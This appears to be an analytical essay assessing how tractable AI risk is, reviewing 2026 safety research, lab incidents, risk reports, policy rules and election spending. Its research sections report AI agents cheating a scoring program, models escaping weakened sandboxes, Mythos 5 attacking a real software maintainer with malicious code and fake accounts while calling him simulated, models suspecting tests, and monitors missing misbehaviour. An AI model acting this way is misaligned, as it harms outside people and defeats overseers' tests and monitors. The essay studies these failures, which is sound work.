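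So extra effort reduces a failure once someone has defined it and built several good tests for it. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks and may relearn bad behavior. The agents would also have no score to improve if a failure had no benchmark. Some failures lack one because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build it. These failures resemble what Wei Dai calls illegible problems.

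The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, usually because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder could tamper with the scoring.

### Fewer escapes from a weakened sandbox

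Anthropic's commercial models have also improved on some measures. In one test, Anthropic weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain a model while it works, and counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, did so in 3.3%.

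Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, and most customers don't use it.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 escapes sandboxes less often and is better at finding security flaws. The drop in escapes is therefore unlikely to be due to the model being less able to find a way out.

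It is harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to safety research. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the trained and untrained models differed only in the training method, so the method must have caused the improvement. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 may differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which change caused the improvement.

### An attack on a real programmer

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could break into a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off some safety filters to see the models' full capabilities. Agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of the 43 with that model.

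In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

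Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run with a fake internet to test whether the model would have stopped if given evidence that they were real. They restarted it just before the attack, from a summary of its earlier work, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person.

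With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task without being asked, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, all but Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

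Mythos 5 also gave poor arguments for its view of the maintainer. For example, it cited a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use these assistants keep such files too. Across all models, every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but they didn't have the information about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

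These results are a reason to be cautious about any benchmark that asks a model what it would do, since Mythos 5 could pass one and still carry out the attack. The length of the interaction may matter too. Chen and colleagues' audits of small models lasted at most five turns, whereas Mythos 5 was deep into a long and frustrating task when it went wrong.

### How newer models behaved

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking challenge, a permitted target and a record of failed attempts. They tested eight models and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge.

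| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it didn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
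| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Anthropic appears to have made rapid progress, since the models it released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked. But the three OpenAI models attacked more often as they became more capable, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Even the 0% for GPT-5.5 isn't very reassuring, because its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often when attacking is easier.

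Opus 4.8, which scored 72% in Chen and colleagues' audit after Anthropic's full alignment training, still tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of these scenarios. The figure might have been higher if the model hadn't often run out of room to work. Its fairly good score on the audit's ten known failures didn't rule out this failure.

### Models that suspect a test

Newer Anthropic models may attack less because they are better aligned, or because they more often notice when their alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of samples. The later Anthropic models mentioned it much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

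UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 also voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had already warned that models were becoming more likely to tell tests from real use.

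In principle, a model's growing suspicion that it is being tested could by itself produce a large fall in the measured attack rate. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the cases where it doesn't suspect an alignment test, and never attacks where it does. If it suspects a test 2% of the time, the measured rate is 59%. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the measured rate is 2.4%, although the model still attacks in 60% of the cases where it doesn't suspect one.

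This is a worst case, because a model that suspects a test might have behaved well anyway. For suspicion alone to explain the drop from 60% to Mythos 5.1's 0.3%, a model would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of cases. So some of the improvement may be real, but a model might also suspect a test without writing it down.

A different suspicion, that nothing in the test is real, can make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave better on the real internet, so its 32% may be too high. But some models also mistake real use for a simulation. Mythos 5 targeted a real person while calling that person simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought nothing was real.

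### What happens outside the tests

Records of real use avoid some of these problems. For Mythos 5.1, the model that attacked in 0.3% of AISI's scenarios, Anthropic reports that monitors flagged unwanted behaviour, such as switching off checks, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions they covered. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, and the monitors found no long-term deception or deliberate underperformance.

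That is encouraging, but 0.01% of a billion completions would still be 100,000. A monitor also counts only the problems it detects. Järviniemi and colleagues say Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident at the company, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified.

The same document shows that a model can improve on one failure while getting worse on another. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and it more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false.

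Companies found other incidents only when they searched for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The outside partner that built the tests had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious.

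The model had no such opportunity in most of the 481 million transcripts, so the four cases among them do not give a failure rate. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, and Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from hacking tests run with the usual safeguards off, so we can infer little from it about the risk to an ordinary customer. But it shows that a model can affect real people before its public release, and that testers and developers were not always ready for this.

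Part of the remedy is ordinary security work. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest tests after the incident. It then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. By the start of October it could resume most testing. Within about two months, these changes probably made another incident less likely, and nobody had to work out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. This work was tractable, though it protects people from only one fairly specific danger.

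It is harder to establish whether better training also helps in real use. The best evidence would come from measuring the same behaviour in real use before and after a change in training, with the same monitor both times. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1 has no such baseline.

### Has the chance of catastrophe fallen?

AI has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe that most concerns people who work on AI risk, so developers cannot measure how often it happens and have to argue from indirect evidence. In the argument about misaligned models in its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the problems it knows about would do little harm on average, and that a model is very unlikely to have a severe, unknown flaw that affects its behaviour everywhere. It also claims that safeguards would probably limit many kinds of damage.

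Some of these steps depend on safety research, including tests of the models' alignment. Anthropic lists test awareness (a model's ability to detect that it is being tested) among the weak points because it may be more common than the company believes. It also warns that as models get larger, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic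 had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed.

If METR is right, safety research can't take much of the credit for the low risk, and that risk may not stay low. In simplified form:

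- chance of catastrophe = chance that a model attempts something catastrophic × chance that the attempt succeeds

Alignment research aims to reduce the chance that a model attempts to cause a catastrophe, but the chance that an attempt succeeds depends on safeguards and on what the model can do. If research cuts the chance of an attempt from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, while the chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the overall chance of catastrophe rises tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

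The research in this example still removed 90% of the risk, because the chance would have been 1 in 1,000 without it. For the same reason, rising risk would not prove that AI risk is intractable. Tractability depends on how the risk compares with what it would have been without the extra work, and nobody observes what it would have been.

AI systems are already becoming more capable of automating AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this capability.

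The ratings involve a lot of judgement. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the year's incidents. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low. But *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes such ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes", since Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether it adds up to a new level. A lower rating would therefore be weak evidence that research had reduced the risk by any particular amount.

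### Research without a scoreboard

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could improve because a program scored every attempt. Much of the research meant to prevent a catastrophe has no such score, so somebody has to judge whether a proposal is good. AI models have so far been bad at this.

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would average 50% and would reach 60% on 92 pairs about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

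The 77% also shows that people disagree about which safety research is promising. If expert judgement is this uncertain, choosing projects well may matter as much as funding more of them.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, argues that if AI systems did more of the safety research, they could produce badly misleading safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. This could happen even if no AI system deliberately sabotaged the research, because people might miss mistakes in work that is hard to check.

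*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would deliberately sabotage safety research while assisting with it in a simulated AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two Anthropic models often refused to take part. The models tested were older than Mythos 5, and the result does not show whether models make honest mistakes.

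Tests of the most dangerous behaviour are also slow. A researcher can test a fix for sycophancy in half an hour, but a failure that appears only after an AI has worked independently for days may take many long runs to observe. Feedback on capabilities is usually easier to get. Chen and colleagues warn that safety research may therefore fall behind capabilities, despite the Singapore Consensus's call for it to keep pace.

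### Why a 92% fall is not 92% of the risk

Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files 92% less often than Mythos 5. If that meant 92% of AI risk had been solved, and doubling safety work had achieved it, AI risk would score 7.9 for solvability on 80,000 Hours' scale.

A more careful estimate should account for what the test leaves out. Suppose this kind of failure accounts for 10% of AI risk and half of the improvement carries over to real use. The share of AI risk solved is then 0.92 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.6%, which scores 5.3. That would still be a very good return on a doubling of effort, but it is a twentieth of the first figure. The 10% and the half are invented, and none of the experiments described here measures either.

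Even the 4.6% figure holds only if harm falls in proportion to the failure rate, which it doesn't if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. If a model has 50 independent opportunities to fail and fails 39% of the time, at least one failure is practically certain. At a failure rate of 3.1%, the chance of at least one is still 79%. In this case, cutting the failure rate by 92% reduces the chance of a disaster by only about a fifth.

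Failure rates also count all failures equally. If 95 of every 100 failures are harmless shortcuts and five are serious attacks, a new training method could cut the failure rate by 92% without preventing any of the attacks.

Outsiders don't know how much extra work went into making Mythos 5.2 safer, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to do it anyway, so a donor can't assume that doubling philanthropic funding again would produce a similar improvement.

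Failure rates can also understate progress. AISI's tighter internet controls reduce the danger without changing any model's score. A new test that exposes a hidden problem raises the measured failure rate, even though it gives researchers a better chance of fixing the problem. If fixing one failure also fixes others that nobody has thought to test for, the benefit is larger than the benchmark measures.

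The rates are most useful for comparing two methods on the same test, as Chen and colleagues did. To turn a rate into a solvability score, a donor would also need to know how much of AI risk comes from the measured failure and how much of it would have gone away without the extra money.

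## Can laws and company rules reduce the risk?

Chen and colleagues could score a training method in half an hour, but nobody can do that with a law. Policy work lowers AI risk only if several things happen in turn. Someone's effort has to get a rule adopted, companies have to comply with it, and their compliance has to make a catastrophe less likely. Multiplying the steps gives a rough estimate:

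- share of AI risk removed = increase in the chance of adoption × share of AI risk that complying companies account for × share of their risk that compliance removes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that doubling the money spent on policy work makes a rule 5 percentage points more likely to pass. The companies that would obey it account for 60% of AI risk, and obeying it removes 10% of their share. The expected reduction is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.3% of AI risk, which scores about 3 for solvability on 80,000 Hours' scale. A much more ambitious rule might remove half of the same companies' risk, but if the extra money made it only 1 point more likely to pass, the expected reduction would also be 0.3%. An ambitious bill with little chance of passing can therefore be worth as much as a modest one, and passing a law is not by itself evidence of lower risk.

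### How far four rules have got

| Rule | Adoption | Compliance by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | in force, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Commission is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | voluntary declaration of November 2026 | too early to observe |
| Anthropic's unilateral pause commitments | dropped in February 2026 | no longer apply |
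| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | introduced in September 2026, not law | nothing to observe |

The EU's AI Act is the furthest along. It requires AI developers to be transparent and to reduce risks, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their AI agents hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of these powers. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

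The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest this. If the exemption applies, the Act won't cover the stage of development at which some of the most serious known incidents occurred. The case also can't show whether the new powers deter OpenAI, because it disclosed its breach in July, before the powers took effect.

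Even a large maximum fine may be a weak incentive if companies don't expect to pay it. A fine of 3% of yearly sales would be $1.5 billion for a company that sells $50 billion a year. If the company thinks it has a 10% chance of paying that fine, the expected cost is $150 million, and on financial grounds alone it would spend no more than that to avoid the fine.

The Paris Call covers some of what the EU's research exemption may leave out. Developers who sign it promise to build ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They also promise to disclose known risks. The promise on independent testing is much weaker. It applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with existing practices, so a company that already allows some outside testing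 could sign without changing anything. On incident reporting, signatories agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk. The Dutch government lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies as signatories, whereas early reports named six countries and ten companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) notes that the declaration remains open to new signatories.

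In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause in some circumstances whether or not its rivals did. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited this decision in calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". A company can withdraw a voluntary rule without a vote or a court case, so a donor who helps bring one about should expect it to last for less time than a law. Dropping the commitments may not have raised the risk much, though, if competitors would have carried on during a pause.

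Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It could have the largest effect of the four if it passed and companies obeyed it, but its introduction is little evidence that either will happen.

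### How much risk could a rule remove?

No one has measured how much any of these rules affects AI risk. For some dangers, though, researchers can estimate how much harm a successful rule would prevent. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) from GovAI, a policy research institute, summarises a study by Luca Righetti of epidemics caused by a lone attacker. Righetti supposed that AI enabled another 10% of people with a science degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

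If a rule on safeguards prevented half of that rise, it would save about 6,000 expected lives a year. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the study gave similar middle estimates, though all with high uncertainty. The study estimates the harm if safeguards fail, so further research would be needed to find out how well a particular rule makes them work.

### Who gets the credit?

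A donor also needs to know whether the rule would have appeared anyway. It is hard to find studies that trace an AI rule, or a change in a company's conduct, to specific advocacy or research. Policy organisations can more easily report what they produced and who listened. In 2025, GovAI's research staff grew from 11 to 17, and 74 people took part in its three-month fellowships. A growing number of companies and government bodies asked its researchers for advice on safety policies and regulation, and people from its programmes went on to places including the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute. This suggests that GovAI has access to decision-makers, but not that any rule would have been different without it.

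Claims about industry lobbying have the same weakness. The Counterfactual, a blog that argues for much more spending on advocacy, points out that Nvidia spent $4.97 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as the year before. The Trump administration then weakened export controls, and the bipartisan GAIN AI Act failed in Congress. The lobbying may well have contributed to both outcomes, but the order of events doesn't show what the government would have done without it.

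Statistics are little help because there are so few rules to compare. Suppose a campaign raises a typical bill's chance of passing from 40% to 45%. A researcher would need about 1,500 bills with the campaign and 1,500 similar bills without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A case study could instead compare successive drafts of one law with each group's proposals, and ask the officials who wrote it where their wording came from. That would be good evidence of whether a group influenced a clause, but weaker evidence of whether the law would have passed without that group's efforts.

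### Spending against an opponent

In technical research, hardly anyone pays to make an experiment fail. In politics, people on the other side spend money to prevent success. Economists often model such contests with a simple formula, in which a is one side's spending, b is the other side's, and p is the chance that the first side wins:

- p = a ÷ (a + b)

Suppose supporters of a safety law spend $20 million and opponents spend $100 million. The supporters' chance of success is 17%. Doubling their budget to $40 million raises it to 29%. But if the opponents also double their spending, the chance falls back to 17%, and the two sides have spent an extra $120 million. If the opponents add only $20 million, the chance is 25%.

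In this model, the supporters' past spending matters less than it does under logarithmic returns. The value of the next dollar is b ÷ (a + b)². If supporters have $20 million and opponents have $100 million, an extra million for the supporters adds 0.69 percentage points. If the supporters had only $1 million, the next million would add 0.98 points, about 1.4 times as much. Under Cotton-Barratt's formula, it would be 20 times as valuable. A shortage of money for advocacy is therefore weaker evidence of a good opportunity than the same shortage in research.

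The formula assumes that a dollar is equally persuasive on both sides and that nothing else affects the result. If voters already agree with the supporters, each dollar the supporters spend may have more effect. If it had three times the effect, their $20 million would count as $60 million and the chance would be 37.5%.

### What the AI money bought in 2026

In the 2026 US elections, AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Leading the Future supports light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has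 significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

Larger totals usually include something else. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million for crypto and AI together, but about $170 million of that was crypto money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies and wealthy individuals before the election. That figure covers donations, some to groups that don't disclose their donors, and recipients don't have to spend the money in the same election. Leading the Future, for instance, had just over $20 million left. The whole sum also can't count as b in the contest formula, because it includes money for the side that wants regulation.

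The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and ran for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him in the Democratic primary, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Under the contest formula, he would have had a 65% chance of winning, but he lost. One loss can't refute that estimate. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the election result is a poor proxy for policy. Leading the Future may still have gained something. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs aimed to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. Other lawmakers may now hesitate to write such rules.

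The AI super PACs' later spending was cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that, shortly before the general election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Backing candidates who are sure to win may earn goodwill but doesn't change who sits in Congress.

Neither network did well where the result was in doubt. Among competitive general-election races, Leading the Future spent the most on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent in Colorado, who lost his seat, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). But it also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary to help a Republican who lost in November.

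Wins like these would be weak evidence of support for AI regulation in any case, because some of the ads didn't mention it. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

Lobbying continues between elections and is even harder to assign to a side, because much of it probably concerns issues other than safety. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same period. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the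 third quarter alone.

Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Sledge notes that the company barred the use of its money on elections. By comparison, the largest safety group able to lobby freely spent $310,000 in 2025. But the rules would govern Anthropic itself, so Public First Action's budget may depend on whether the company still supports the proposed rules.

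### Broad support, low priority

Americans tend to favour AI regulation but rank AI low among political issues. The Counterfactual cites 73% support for safety mandates. In the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll, AI came near the bottom of 30 issues at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living and 75% for healthcare. Politicians may therefore lose few votes by ignoring the majority who favour mandates, but a donor who cares about little besides AI can withdraw a lot of money.

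A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that this opposition helped to shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. But the public's concerns about AI are mostly different from those of safety advocates, so a politician can satisfy these voters by blocking a data centre without addressing the risks from AI models.

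The Counterfactual proposes spending billions on media and coalitions to turn this mild support into political pressure. It notes that *The AI Doc*, a well-reviewed film, sold roughly 64,000 cinema tickets, while *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media, reached 100 million households through Netflix. This is a good argument for choosing a streaming service over cinemas, but it isn't evidence that viewers would vote differently. For that, the essay relies mainly on the example of Ronald Reagan, who said that the television film *The Day After* had affected his thinking on nuclear disarmament.

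### Sudden openings or undone gains

One hopeful reading of this evidence is that chances to pass rules open suddenly, and people who have prepared can use them. Within five months of OpenAI's disclosure in July, the Commission had asked two leading companies for explanations and was reportedly preparing formal cases, which it could do because the AI Act already existed. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Paris Call followed in November and builds on earlier agreements such as the safety commitments from the Seoul AI summit. The timing suggests that the incidents helped, although nobody has shown that they caused either declaration.

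If this reading is right, policy work will look useless most of the time. Suppose an opening has a 10% chance of appearing in any year, and a team that costs $2 million a year would make a good rule 20 percentage points more likely if one appeared. On average, the team adds 2 percentage points a year to the chance of a good rule, or 1 point per million dollars, which is more than the 0.69 points in the contest example. But a five-year grant would have a 59% chance of ending before any opening appeared, and a funder who judged the team by its results would probably stop funding it.

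On a less hopeful reading, competition between companies and between countries undoes most gains. Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments, and the two countries with the most advanced AI industries stayed out of the Paris Call. A strict rule may also drive work elsewhere. In the example at the start, a rule covered companies responsible for 60% of AI risk and removed a tenth of their share, or 6% of the total. If a third of the risky work moved to companies outside the rule, the rule would remove only 4%, and less if the companies doing that work were more careless.

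The events of 2026 fit the hopeful reading better on adopting rules, but the pessimistic one better on keeping them. The EU's case against OpenAI and Anthropic could change this. If the Commission decides that the Act covers internal tests, and both companies contain their agents more securely as a result, a law will have changed how companies handle the kind of failure that safety researchers worry about. If it decides that the research exemption applies, such tests will be left to the companies' own rules, which they can drop.

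## How can tractability be judged when nobody knows how hard the problem is?

Past results are only a partial guide to tractability, because the next doubling of effort will go toward the problems that remain. Much of the remaining work on AI risk is figuring out how to control systems that don't exist yet. Experts disagree about whether ordinary engineering will be enough, whether it will take a long research effort, or whether nobody can do it in time.

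Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* set out three scenarios, each of which still has defenders. In the optimistic one, the safety methods developers already had would largely be enough. In the intermediate one, AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make an AI system safe once it is far more capable than people, so the world has to avoid building such systems.

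### Easy, hard or out of reach

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that alignment is far less difficult than Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, says. One of its answers is simply not to reward AI systems for bad actions. A reader replied that this assumes developers are aiming for alignment.

Most of today's models behave well most of the time, which seems to support the optimists. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current models "pretty well aligned". He thinks it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, or those of an average person. Yet he remains very worried about future models. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated on a podcast,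 and a main point of disagreement was how much we can infer about later systems from today's good behaviour.

The usual reason for doubt is that training rewards a model for high scores, which it can get without sharing its developers' goals. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. Hinton also compares people supervising a much smarter system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

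People in the middle think the problem is hard but that more work would help a lot. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who writes that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Jan Leike said in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) that the OpenAI team he then co-led aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by mid-2027.

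Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds the third position. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones. It predicts human extinction if researchers build one with anything like current methods. In an August 2026 debate, Yudkowsky called superalignment (aligning superintelligence) "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). His opponent, Geoffrey Irving, signalled strong disagreement. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Irving's organisation, Resolution, so the grant is partly a bet against Yudkowsky's view.

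MIRI is pessimistic about technical research under anything like the current schedule, but it doesn't consider AI risk as a whole intractable. Bensinger and colleagues think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe.

Paul Christiano's views fall between the last two positions. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke for himself in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations of AI, but doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the rest of the solution while rapidly improving themselves.

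Several weak approaches could still give a good chance that at least one works. If four independent approaches each had a 20% chance, that chance would be 59%. But if all four depend on people spotting a clever deception, they may fail together, and the chance would be closer to 20%.

Surveys of AI researchers don't settle how tractable AI risk is. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and that a majority thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. But a researcher could think alignment is harder and still believe that doubling the effort would solve a tenth of the problem, or almost none of it. Most respondents were also not safety specialists, and they answered before AI agents had begun breaking into other organisations' systems.

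### Counting person-years

Chris Olah of Anthropic once drew the possible difficulty of AI safety as a line with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP and impossible. P vs. NP is an open question about whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, tries to place alignment on this line by comparing how much work each effort took.

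| Effort | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P vs. NP (unsolved) | 3,000–6,000 so far | about 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment (unfinished) | 3,600–27,000 so far | since 2001 |

The essay's figures are rough estimates from AI models. The range for alignment is so wide because the models mostly started from McAleese's headcount but raised it by different amounts to account for people he had missed.

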